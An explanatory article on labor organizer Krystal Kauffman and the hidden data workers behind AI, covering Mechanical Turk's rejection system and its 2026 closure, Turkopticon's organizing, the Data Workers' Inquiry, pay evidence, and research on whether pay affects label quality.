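# Krystal Kauffman on the Hidden Data Labor Behind AI

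## Who is Krystal Kauffman, and what work does she describe?

Krystal Kauffman is a data worker, labor organizer and researcher in the United States. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people who label data and rate outputs, and that the companies profiting from this labor underpay these workers and keep them out of sight. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she wrote that the workers who made today's automation possible are "the least visible in the system."

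Data workers are paid to produce, label, check or rate data for AI systems. A label is the answer a worker attaches to an item, such as "pedestrian" for a figure in a street photograph, and models learn from large numbers of labels. Content moderators, who decide which posts a social network takes down, are data workers too, since their decisions can train automatic filters. Some data workers have jobs at outsourcing companies, while others do crowdwork, which consists of small tasks that a platform offers online to a large pool of people. Kauffman did crowdwork on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and closed in 2026.

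She signed up in 2015 because, by her own account, she needed to work from home, and the work became her full-time job. At the beginning of 2020 she became an organizer with Turkopticon, a group run by Mechanical Turk workers, and she later became its lead organizer. She is also a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute with staff in several countries, and a Public Voices Fellow with The OpEd Project, which coaches new opinion writers. DAIR's profile page, *Krystal Kauffman*, also lists a decade as a community organizer on political and issue campaigns, and training in geology.

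Most of the tasks were ordinary. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls transcribing conversations, sorting YouTube videos so that searches would return the right ones, and marking people, cars and traffic signals in photographs. She enjoyed the jobs from a client called GeoHIVE, which had her look for whales, nesting cranes and Galápagos tortoises in aerial and satellite images. One day she was asked to find footpaths and tire tracks at border crossings in a desert. She did a few of these tasks, without being told where the desert was or who wanted the information, and then stopped.

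### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon called a unit of work a "Human Intelligence Task," or HIT, and called the person or company that posted it a requester. Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, as they appeared online shortly before the closure, described most of what happened to a HIT.

Before someone could work on the marketplace, Amazon reviewed their application, collected tax information and ran an automated identity check. Anyone who failed the check could not work there, and the decision was final. Accepted workers saw a list of HITs for which they held the right qualifications, which were a kind of tag on their accounts. Some qualifications came from questionnaires about the worker's life and habits. The "Masters" qualification came from Amazon's statistical models of past performance, and workers could not apply for it. Kauffman complains that a platform could shut her out of a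 task because she had ticked a box saying she owned no iPhone.

Accepting a HIT started a timer. If time ran out, the HIT went back to the pool. Workers could also return a task they found impossible without harming their record. After submission, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject the work. Approved work was paid to a US bank account or, for many workers abroad, only as an Amazon gift card. If the requester rejected the work, the worker was not paid, but the requester still owned the answers because Amazon's rules gave requesters all submitted work. The worker could ask the requester to reconsider. Amazon took no part in the decision and described the site in its terms of use as a "venue" where requesters and workers met.

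Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters used this rating to decide who could take their next task. Kauffman and her co-author Adrienne Williams wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2023 that most requesters turned away anyone below 99%, though they gave no figure for "most." If a worker had 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester then rejected 100 more, the rating would drop to 1,000 out of 1,100, or about 91%. To get back to 99%, the worker would need 8,900 more approvals without a single rejection, starting with requesters who accepted lower ratings. A worker with 100,000 approvals would still have a 99.9% rating after the same 100 rejections.

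Mass rejections, in which a requester refuses a whole batch of finished work, therefore hurt newcomers most. Rejecting the work cost the requester nothing and meant they did not have to pay for it.

Kauffman and Williams put most weight on the fact that workers had to prove their identity while requesters could stay anonymous, and one with a bad reputation could come back under a new name. Amazon had a legal reason for part of the check on workers, since US tax rules require it to collect taxpayer details. It also held requesters' payment details, so they were anonymous chiefly to workers. But Amazon may not always have known who they were either. Turkopticon's organizers say that after a requester called AI Insights rejected some 70,000 tasks, an Amazon representative asked them what name it was now using. When a worker disputed a rejection, Amazon's contact form gave the requester the worker's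 name and e-mail address.

### Turkopticon

Workers first defended themselves against bad requesters by warning each other. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon for that purpose in 2009 (Kauffman says 2008), when they were entering graduate school. It had a database of reviews and a browser extension that let workers read them while browsing Amazon's listings. At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used it to write reviews, according to Irani's history, *Turkopticon* (2025).

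In Irani's view, the reviews helped individuals avoid trouble during those first ten years, but Amazon did nothing about the causes and came to rely on unpaid volunteers to look after its workforce. In 2019 Irani won a grant and invited everyone who had ever contributed to the project to a series of workshops, where forty workers debated what it should become. They spent the money on training workers to organize instead of hiring a professional organizer. From then on, only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. Sherry Stanley, from rural West Virginia, was the first worker to serve as lead organizer, and Kauffman succeeded her.

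Much of what the new organization did was casework. It helped people whose accounts Amazon had suspended by mistake, explained new tax forms, and sent Amazon a weekly list of requesters with poor approval records. Computer Weekly reported that during one wave of payment-related suspensions, Turkopticon's online form drew around 150 reports within a few days and 305 within about two weeks. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times in October 2026, Krista Pawloski, another lead organizer, put the totals at more than 1,000 suspensions corrected and more than half a million reviews of requesters.

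The campaigning went less well. In a 2020 survey, workers overwhelmingly agreed that mass rejections were unfair, and a petition followed. It asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker's rating, but not to abolish rejection, since the organizers conceded that some workers do bad work. For example, if a requester rejected everything, only the first ten rejections in a day would count. A few thousand people signed. Amazon met the organizers over three years and, by their account, admitted that the rejections in a case they brought were unfair, but said it could not remove them from the workers' records.

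Nearly all of this comes from Turkopticon's side. Irani co-founded the project, worked alongside its committee, and had an organizer review the text. The chapter is therefore a good record of what Turkopticon wanted and tried, but a weaker source on why Amazon refused.

By 2024, most data labeling had moved to other platforms, and many Mechanical Turk workers had accounts on several of them. In May of that year, Kauffman announced that Turkopticon would advocate for data workers everywhere.

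### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Kauffman's research also broadened in 2024, when she joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. In *Dual Roles in the Data Workers' Inquiry Project*, she describes helping participants work out their research methods, their audience and a form for their results, and proofreading their writing. She also says the project changed how she saw her own position. She had more work and better pay than most data workers in Africa or Latin America, and she had not known that some content moderators had to fight for a break of a few minutes.

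Kauffman and six co-authors, including Miceli and Dinika, describe the method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025). They took the idea from a 100-question questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880, on the view that only workers could fully describe the conditions they lived under. Between 2023 and 2025, the project engaged 25 data workers in ten countries as "community researchers" for 50 to 70 hours each, paid at the hourly rate of an entry-level academic in Germany. The Data Workers' Inquiry website gives the number as 19, which may be an older count. Each worker received training in research methods, chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and picked a format for the finished piece. Lawyers checked every piece before publication, and the workers kept authorship and ownership.

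The result was 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. In Germany, three moderators of Facebook and Instagram posts made a podcast with disguised voices so they could name their employer despite having signed confidentiality agreements. Alexis Chávez wrote about Amazon paying Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards and what that meant in countries with unstable currencies.

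To be recruited, community researchers had to be data workers and be involved in organizing at some level. Miceli and colleagues say the organizing requirement was for safety, because people who talk about their employers risk being fired or sued, and those with organizing experience are more likely to have the contacts and knowledge to cope.

That is a sensible way to protect people, but it produces a poor sample. Such testimony can establish that a practice exists, trace step by step how a rule affects the person subject to it, as with the approval rating, and reveal things that no company has reason to publish. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But the 21 works can't be used to estimate how common a practice is. People join organizing efforts because something at work has gone wrong, so few of them will be contented workers or people who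 tried the job for a week and left. The bias may also run the other way, since the most frightened workers and those with the least time are unlikely to volunteer. Interviewing colleagues adds more people, though mostly from the same circles. Nobody can correct for these biases without knowing how the 25 differ from data workers at large, and there is no census of data workers to compare them with.

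The paper presents a method and leaves the findings to the individual works. It acknowledges that the authors' editing risked diluting a worker's voice, and that one community researcher turned out to favor the free-market policies that the project opposes. Kauffman's own story calls for the same caution, because she worked full time in the United States for years and then became an organizer. Her experience is good evidence of what Mechanical Turk could be like for someone who depended on it, but little evidence about the typical account holder.

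### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped admitting new customers to the marketplace on July 30, 2026, and announced on August 25 that it would shut the marketplace down on September 30. In a homepage notice, Amazon cited an "assessment" as the reason and did not elaborate. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers saw the announcement on their screens; most of those she encountered heard from each other, and Amazon sent a bulk e-mail two days later.

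Pawloski and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) both confirm that the closure went ahead on the announced date. Amazon offered to settle workers' accounts and promised to pay for all approved HITs on the normal schedule. Requesters could still reject pending work, and so refuse to pay for it, until October 30, a month after the marketplace shut. Any work they had not judged by then was approved automatically. Workers also had until October 30 to check their payment details, but Amazon extended that deadline to November 30 in an update dated November 12, after the original date had passed. Workers can see their transaction history until January 28, 2027. The FAQs contain no offer of compensation for lost income or help finding other work.

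Kauffman responds to that gap in her September 1 article. She asks who is responsible for people whose labor makes technological progress possible, and her answer includes a call for legislation. She reports that Amazon and its supporters have long argued that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job. Five weeks' notice is easy to defend if the work was only a source of extra money. She replies that she had no meaningful choice, and that others had built their livelihoods on the platform over many years.

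It is unclear how many others the closure affects. Kauffman writes that it will leave hundreds of thousands of workers without the platform. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) points out that the usual figure of more than 500,000 comes from Amazon's own product documentation, not a recent count. Amazon had not said how many workers were still active. Pawloski described a marketplace that had been in decline for years, though some people still worked on it full time. Far fewer people may have lost a real income than once registered.

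Kauffman's claim that the labor is still needed is better supported. The Next Web reports that the market for labeled data has grown, and that companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit the people who supply it. But the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, and they may not select a person who spent ten years tagging photographs for a few cents each.

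## Are data workers hidden and underpaid, as she says?

Kauffman calls data workers hidden because the public does not know that AI products rely on human workers, the workers do not know whom or what they are working for, and lawmakers have written few rules with them in mind. Each of these complaints needs its own evidence. She also says the workers are underpaid, which is easier to measure, although the figure politicians cite most is about ten years old.

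### What the public sees

"It's supposed to look like these products are magic," Kauffman told ABC News (2024). After Amazon executives declined to say what data had trained the company's Titan models, Kauffman wrote on Turkopticon's blog that her one request was to "please see the workers."

Companies do withhold much about who does their data work. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026), a study for SOMO, a Dutch research center that studies multinationals, uses public records to identify at least 30 outside firms that together did data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The true number is probably higher. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services had helped build their models.

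Yet Amazon advertised the same workers to its business customers as a round-the-clock workforce, in sales material for a product that adds human review to software. Consumers heard little about them. Kelle Howson, a researcher on the Fairwork project at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Vice for *AI Isn't Artificial or Intelligent* (2022) that it was impossible to be sure companies obscured the workers on purpose, but that doing so suited their business.

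Academics often say little about their data workers too, though they have less to gain from silence. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details about human annotators from 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. On a test set, the model agreed with the checked answers about as well as human readers agreed with each other. Researchers usually reported how they had recruited annotators and how many items were labeled, but often left out the annotators' pay, training and social background. Reporting improved over the period.

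Not every worker wants more attention. *Voices of Workers* (2022), a study of Mechanical Turk, found resistance to publicity among crowdworkers, and experiences too varied for any single description. This makes it harder for anyone, including Kauffman, to speak on their behalf. It is a weaker excuse for companies to withhold information, because they could publish how many people worked on a product and what they earned without naming anyone.

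### What the workers see: GeoHIVE and Appen

Kauffman's main example of not knowing is the border-crossing job she gave up. Each set held 10 to 15 aerial or satellite photographs and paid 25 to 65 cents. At the lowest rate, a worker had to finish 29 sets an hour, about one every two minutes, to reach the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The client, GeoHIVE, had given Kauffman wildlife and solar panels to mark since late 2016, so she had seen no reason to look into it. After the switch, she and other workers looked into who GeoHIVE was. Kauffman writes that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite-imagery company now called Vantor, which had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. She cites contracts from 2019 and 2020, and one from 2022 worth $202 million to serve nine US agencies.

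She infers from this that her labels may have helped the government catch people crossing a border. The suspicion is reasonable, given the owner's customers and what the tasks required, but she has no document connecting those photographs to any contract. In 2023, she and Adrienne Williams wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the labels might be used either to help refugees or to detain them. Her 2026 article sounds more certain, though she still says only that she could easily have contributed to arrests.

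She wrote that article in response to an investigation of Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers to produce language data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), republished by the Pulitzer Center, identified $17 million in US military contracts awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Work worth $145,000 was related to the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Two other contracts mentioned Somali, and Appen hired Somali speakers in Kenya. One, who had left Somalia as a child and was living in a Kenyan refugee camp, transcribed recordings of news and public meetings. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for.

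In Kauffman's summary, Appen's workers had unknowingly worked for the US military and contributed to surveillance of Palestine and Venezuela, among other places. The Bureau's headline is nearly as firm, but the article says only that the workers "may have been" involved. The reporters could not link the refugee's transcripts to a military contract. They also could not tell whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process intercepted speech, to test a new system or to train a crew.

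They had much better evidence that the workers did not know what their work was for. Appen told none of the workers that the military might be a client, and nine former managers said its defense projects were closely guarded. One manager of Somali teams did not always know why a client wanted the data. Kauffman's claim that workers cannot see the purpose of their labor is therefore well supported, but the same secrecy leaves her unable to prove what that purpose was.

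Her remedy is a box that workers could tick to exclude themselves from projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. The software would be simple, since platforms already sort people by the phones they own. Getting honest information from clients would be harder, because they would have to declare the purpose of each task, and those with secret work have a motive to withhold it. Some data also has no settled purpose when workers produce it. A map of desert footpaths can guide a rescue team or a border patrol, and Appen built up a catalogue of recordings and text that it later sold to various buyers.

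Refusal can also cost a worker income. The union AWU-CWA, which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for violent or otherwise sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. One worker expected to run out of tasks after opting out. A worker who used a military opt-out could also lose income unless the platform had enough other work to offer.

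A duty to disclose known military and police clients would be easier to enforce than one that depends on judging every possible use. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, similarly asks companies to tell workers who the client is and what the project is for.

### What the law sees

Kauffman complains that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework to protect data workers. Independent contractors are the least protected, because US law doesn't guarantee them a minimum wage, overtime pay or workers' compensation. Mechanical Turk's workers were independent contractors. But about four in five of the people in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey were employees of outsourcing firms, with the same basic rights as other employees, so her description fits crowdworkers better than it fits these employees.

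In September 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a letter asking nine companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, how they treated both groups of data workers. The other signers included Senators Bernie Sanders, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren. The letter did not give the workers any rights. Kauffman credits Jayapal and Markey but says Congress usually worries about AI's effect on conventional jobs. Silva finds most governments outside the United States "oblivious" to these workers, though the International Labour Organization is drafting binding standards for work on digital platforms.

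Data workers in Kenya are not hidden, and officials there celebrate outsourcing as a source of jobs. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes how Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, laid off more than 1,000 people when Meta ended its contract with the firm in April 2026. Neither company accepted responsibility for the workers beyond the legal minimum. Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law.

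### AI Insights and the 1% figure

In August 2022, during a slow season on Mechanical Turk, the requester AI Insights posted more than 70,000 HITs. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* puts the number above 75,000. The HITs were simple multiple-choice tasks, and AI Insights had a record of approving 99% of submitted work, so workers took the whole batch quickly. AI Insights then rejected all the work without explanation. Some workers' approval ratings fell too low for them to qualify for any other work.

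Amazon replied that it could not mediate. Workers had always heard that nobody could reverse a rejection after 30 days, but more than 40 days later a few of these rejections changed to approvals. The reversals stopped the same day. Turkopticon gathered reports for *Amazon, we need some answers* from 35 workers who had submitted a total of 3,639 HITs. Four of them had received reversals on 121 HITs, about 3% of the total. Turkopticon could not find out whether Amazon or the requester had made the reversals.

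Amazon told Vice that requesters rejected less than 1% of work overall, that workers could check a requester's record before accepting a task, and that it had improved its handling of mass rejections since the incident. Vice reported no details of the improvement. In 2024, Amazon repeated the 1% figure to ABC News and added that it could suspend offenders.

A low average rejection rate is compatible with what happened to these workers. If a marketplace handles 10 million tasks and one requester rejects 70,000 of them, the overall rate is 0.7%, but the people who did those tasks lose all their pay for them. Checking AI Insights' record would not have protected these workers, because it was excellent. But Amazon's figure does show that mass rejection was not typical, and that low pay on Mechanical Turk must have had other causes.

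### What an hour of work paid

Unpaid time is one of them. Suppose a HIT pays 10 cents and takes 60 seconds, for nominal pay of $6.00 an hour. If the worker also spends 20 seconds finding each task, they can complete only 45 an hour, and the pay drops to $4.50. If requesters then reject 10% of the work, it drops to $4.05. With a rejection rate of 1%, in line with Amazon's average, the worker would earn about $4.46. At that rate, searching costs the worker $1.50 an hour and rejection less than five cents.

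The time a task takes is also easy to underestimate. In Turkopticon's *Newsletter 28* (2023), Kauffman describes being asked to identify the emotion in a sentence about a man who drops his ice cream and begins to cry. The options included frustration, regret and anger as well as the seemingly obvious sadness, and she spent one to two minutes deciding. If the 10-cent task in the example took two minutes, with the same search time and 10% rejection rate, real pay would be $2.31 an hour.

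Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, calculated hourly earnings from the logs of a browser plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The logs covered 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work.

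This is the source of the $1.77 in the 2023 letter to the nine companies, as published by the office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. The measurement was much better than asking people to remember what they had earned. The figure depends on how one counts overlapping tasks and the gaps between them, and other methods gave medians of up to $2.11. The median also gives each worker equal weight, and half of them had logged about six hours or less, so it reflects beginners and occasional workers as much as people who lived on the work. Kauffman, who learned to find the better tasks, recalls making a few dollars an hour when work was steady. The newest data behind the figure was more than six years old when the lawmakers used it, and the marketplace has since closed, so the figure is now only historical.

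The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey is more useful on current conditions. Its respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $21.00 for full-time employees. A quarter of all respondents relied on public assistance.

Fifteen dollars is twice the federal minimum, but many states set a higher one. Missouri's was $13.75 at the time and about to rise to $15. Kauffman and Williams had written in 2023 that US data workers typically make little above minimum wage, which is about right when compared with these higher state minimums. Unpaid time lowers the real rate here too. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid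 for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would make $11.76 an hour. More than half of respondents received nothing for taking qualification tests.

The organizers tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and 160 volunteers cannot represent a workforce that the two groups estimate at tens of thousands. Selection is less likely to have skewed the reported wages than the opinions, because a dissatisfied rater often earns the same as a satisfied one at the same firm.

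Pay in Kenya is far lower. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers there in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A person earning $250 a month for 50-hour weeks makes about $1.15 an hour. Workers who saw graphic material more often did not earn more. The researchers reached respondents through a data workers' collective, so this sample also leans toward organized workers. Still, the pay figures are consistent with the account of a worker Arends interviewed, who was making about $230 a month before tax after more than ten years at Sama.

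Appen told SOMO that its new rates guarantee all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said much the same. For piecework, that guarantee depends on how accurately the company estimates the time a task takes. Local minimums can also be very low. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a collection of news articles for testing language software, based its crowdworkers' pay on Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour, a rate that would be illegal for an employee in the United States. Workers still rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for fairness, though the score covered task design and the organizers' responsiveness as well as pay.

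Specialists are the data workers most likely to be exceptions to Kauffman's account, but the research projects that publish their rates do not pay them lavishly. *MRMR* (2025), a test of search systems, paid annotators working in their own university subjects a base rate of $7 an hour. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) paid $10 to experienced freelancers who had each earned more than $50,000 on the platform Upwork. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid its student annotators about €18.30. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid general crowdworkers in the United States and Britain $12, more than the *MRMR* specialists or the experienced freelancers received.

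These are planned rates, based on the researchers' own estimates of the time needed, and university budgets are weak evidence of what an AI company pays a doctor or a lawyer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity removed two much higher wages as outliers before calculating their overall median, so some people in the field are better paid. But a biologist with a doctorate told them that people without advanced degrees were now doing the same work as the experts. Kauffman's account of pay comes from crowdwork, and applying it to specialists would require better data on them.

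### Did the workers choose it?

Defenders of the platforms reply that nobody forces people to do data work. Scale AI emphasizes that its contractors decide when and how much they work. Many workers value that freedom. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviews, people with illnesses, disabilities or children to look after said that flexible remote work let them earn an income they could not earn elsewhere, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. More than half of those surveyed also had another job. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010) found that most American workers on the platform treated it as a secondary source of income, while workers in India more often relied on it as their main source.

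Kauffman replies that she had no meaningful choice in 2015 because she was ill and lived in a small community where no company offered remote work, which was rare anywhere. She adds that data work was marketed to people such as single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, who often faced the same barriers.

Her answer refutes the claim that accepting a low wage shows the wage to be fair. Someone with only one option will take it at almost any wage, which proves only that the alternative was worse. Amazon's point that it never intended Mechanical Turk as a full-time job has even less bearing on pay, since two dollars an hour is the same rate whether someone works five hours or fifty. People also can't choose terms they cannot see. The workers who trusted AI Insights' 99% record did not agree to work for nothing, and Kauffman did not knowingly agree to map border crossings for a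 defense contractor.

The defenders have a better argument: if these jobs are the best that some people can get, a rule that makes them more expensive could leave those people with fewer tasks or none. Kauffman herself condemns what Mechanical Turk paid but also mourns the income workers lost when it closed. Those positions are consistent if requesters could have paid more and still wanted the work. Some clearly could. Google's search raters, employed through the contractor Appen, got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023 after they organized. But about a year later, Google ended its contract with Appen and moved the work to other suppliers, citing efficiency.

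## Do working conditions change the quality of the data?

Companies would have a selfish reason to treat data workers better if bad conditions produced bad labels. This argument often appears alongside Kauffman's, but it comes from other people.

### Who makes the claim

In Vice's profile of Kauffman, two researchers linked working conditions to data quality. Chinasa Okolo, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, said that low pay and rushed labeling affect the quality of datasets, and that she had come across bots and junk answers when using Mechanical Turk herself. Jennifer King, a data policy fellow at Stanford, said that companies that don't pay for quality won't get it. Kauffman herself objected to people calling the work "unskilled," because workers have to study material and pass tests before they can take certain tasks, and they learn new things in the process.

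She returned to this theme in July 2024 at the launch of the Data Workers' Inquiry. *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024) contains edited excerpts from the event, in which Kauffman says that the skills should be recognized and transferable. Another speaker, Mophat Okinyi, had checked other people's labels on a project for OpenAI in Kenya, and he said that frustrated workers labeled inaccurately. He also blamed their treatment for some of the false statements that language models make up. His first claim is an eyewitness report from someone whose job was to find errors. The second is much weaker, because the project he described involved labeling violent and sexual text, which has little to do with whether a model gets its facts right.

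In the two interviews, her essays on data work, and the article she wrote with Williams for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kauffman does not say that poor pay or treatment makes labels worse. The topics listed for her appearance on The People's AI podcast episode *The Invisible (and Underpaid) Data Workers Behind the "Magic" of AI* don't include it either, though she may have said it in conversation. She came closest in her essay *What I Have Learned From International Turkers* (Kauffman, 2021), where she complained that requesters who want English speakers often admit only US residents and so miss "great workers" elsewhere. That implies requesters get worse data than they could, but because of whom they hire, not what they pay.

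Turkopticon, the organization Kauffman led, tells requesters on its website that "low cost, high quality" is a myth. In *Responsible AI starts with the data supply chain*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes technology companies, makes the general claim that the conditions under which people produce data directly affect the quality and safety of the AI built on it.

### Does more pay buy better work?

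Ho, Suri and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Each worker accepted 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling errors. The researchers then randomly promised some workers an extra dollar regardless of performance, promised others the dollar only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and didn't mention a bonus to the rest.

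Workers given an unconditional one-dollar bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers given no bonus. Tripling the pay therefore raised the share of errors found by 6.5 percentage points. A conditional one-dollar bonus had the same average effect and cost less. Both effects were narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036 and p = 0.042).

Most earlier experiments had found no link between pay and quality, according to the literature review in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021). Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. In one study, low pay slowed recruitment but did not make the data worse. A smaller number of studies did find a link, including one that paid $4, $8 and $10 an hour and generally got better results at the higher rates. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a toolkit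 for running crowdsourced tasks, cites another study in which quality rose with pay up to a certain level and then fell.

Ho and colleagues think differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. If a task is easy, or the requester has spelled out exactly what counts as good work, people do it well even for little money, so raising the pay doesn't improve the results. Higher pay can help with proofreading because a second read-through turns up more errors. In further experiments on four kinds of task, bonuses helped only where workers who spent longer did better work. The size of the bonus also mattered, and one of the discouraging studies had offered only 3 cents on top of 30.

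A raise might also work by making people feel fairly treated. On oDesk, a market for larger jobs, Gilchrist and colleagues hired people at $3 an hour and raised the rate to $4 once they had accepted. These workers outperformed people who were hired at $3 or $4 and got no raise. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect on Mechanical Turk, but workers there did equally well whether they learned of the extra money before or after accepting the task. Gratitude may matter less when the requester is a stranger the worker will never deal with again.

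### Who ends up doing the work

In the main proofreading experiment, workers learned about the bonus only after they had taken the job, so the same mix of people worked at every rate of pay. This is a good way to measure how pay affects effort, but it can't show whether better pay would attract more skilled workers or keep experienced ones from leaving. If Kauffman is right that the work takes learning, those effects could be larger than the effect on effort.

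There is less evidence on this question. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about how they chose tasks and how much effort they made. The lowest pay respondents said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. Seventy-three percent said bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said the same of higher pay. One warned that very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take the batch, which could explain why quality sometimes falls when pay rises.

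These answers call for some caution. Seventy percent of respondents also said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the median of $1.77 an hour that Hara and colleagues had measured. The survey's researchers had already discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete, even though they admitted only workers with approval ratings of at least 97%.

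That number also suggests that approval ratings are a weak filter, since more than a quarter of the responses from workers with good ratings were unusable. Other filters had worse problems. The Masters qualification shut out everyone who joined after 2019 because, according to Huang and colleagues, Amazon no longer awarded it. Some requesters set a minimum response time to stop people from rushing, but workers reported that they did something else until the time was up. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), based on interviews with 52 requesters, argues that filters that overlook workers' expertise make the data worse. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), which lists Kauffman as the contact but not as the author, recommends testing workers for the specific skill a task requires. Improving the filters would cost requesters much less than tripling everyone's pay.

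### Rushing and the fear of rejection

Piece rates reward speed. Someone who finishes a task in half the time doubles their hourly pay, provided the requester accepts the answer.

Hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure if the employer also sets the pace. In the 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. An AI trainer writing in The Spinoff in October 2025 described projects that paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and then about $14 an hour until the task timed out. On many of them, the trainer had to accept the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit poor work.

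More time does not always produce better labels, though. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) describes a video-labeling project with 674 Mechanical Turk workers, in which the slower workers were only slightly more accurate. Time had a correlation of 0.227 with recall, the share of the things in a video that a worker caught, and 0.036 with precision, the share of a worker's marks that were correct. But some slow workers may have taken longer because they found the task hard, so comparing different workers doesn't show how a hurried worker would have done with more time.

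Fear of rejection appears to have made workers more thorough, which critics of the platform might not expect. Ho and colleagues told half of their proofreaders that finding a single error would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers normally do more than the minimum because they think a requester might reject careless work.

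In proofreading, the right answer is also the one that pleases the requester, but the two can differ when a task calls for judgment. Turkopticon says Amazon's patents suggest that the platform rated workers partly by comparing their answers with other people's. Under such a system, the only worker with the right answer looks like a bad worker, so it is safer to guess what everyone else will say.

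Fear also affects which tasks workers accept. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analyzed 437 comments that workers posted about Amazon's participation agreement and found that they avoided new requesters and chose low-risk tasks. A new requester with a difficult, ambiguous job may therefore not attract the workers who are most careful about their ratings.

Distrust can corrupt the data more directly. More than half of the workers in the Huang survey said that questions about age would make them answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said so about gender. They had reason to be wary, because a requester could sometimes find a worker's full name and photographs by searching for the ID attached to their answers. Anyone who used such a dataset to compare how women and men judge a text would put many people in the wrong group. Higher pay would not fix this if workers still expected requesters to misuse the information.

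### Unclear instructions and unknown purposes

One worker quoted by Turkopticon had 57 HITs rejected by a requester whose images were sometimes blurry. The worker wrote to ask whether a recognizable tiger still counted if the picture was blurry. About six weeks later, the worker had still received no answer.

The right answer depends on what the images are for. The blurry one is useful for counting tigers but not for a field guide that needs sharp photographs. In the Huang survey, 69% of workers said that knowing a question's purpose would help when subjective tasks confused them, more than chose any other kind of information. A worker who knows the purpose can also notice when following the instructions would defeat it. But most of the Venezuelan data workers whom Julián Posada of Yale studied did not know who they were working for or what the work was for, according to Democracy Now!'s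 *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

The survey records what workers think would help, but it doesn't measure whether their labels improved when they got it. The evidence for giving them good examples is stronger. *DialCrowd 2.0* cites a 2016 study in which well-chosen examples, with explanations, improved quality more than test questions with known answers did. A menu that let workers report problems with a task brought no immediate improvement in the data.

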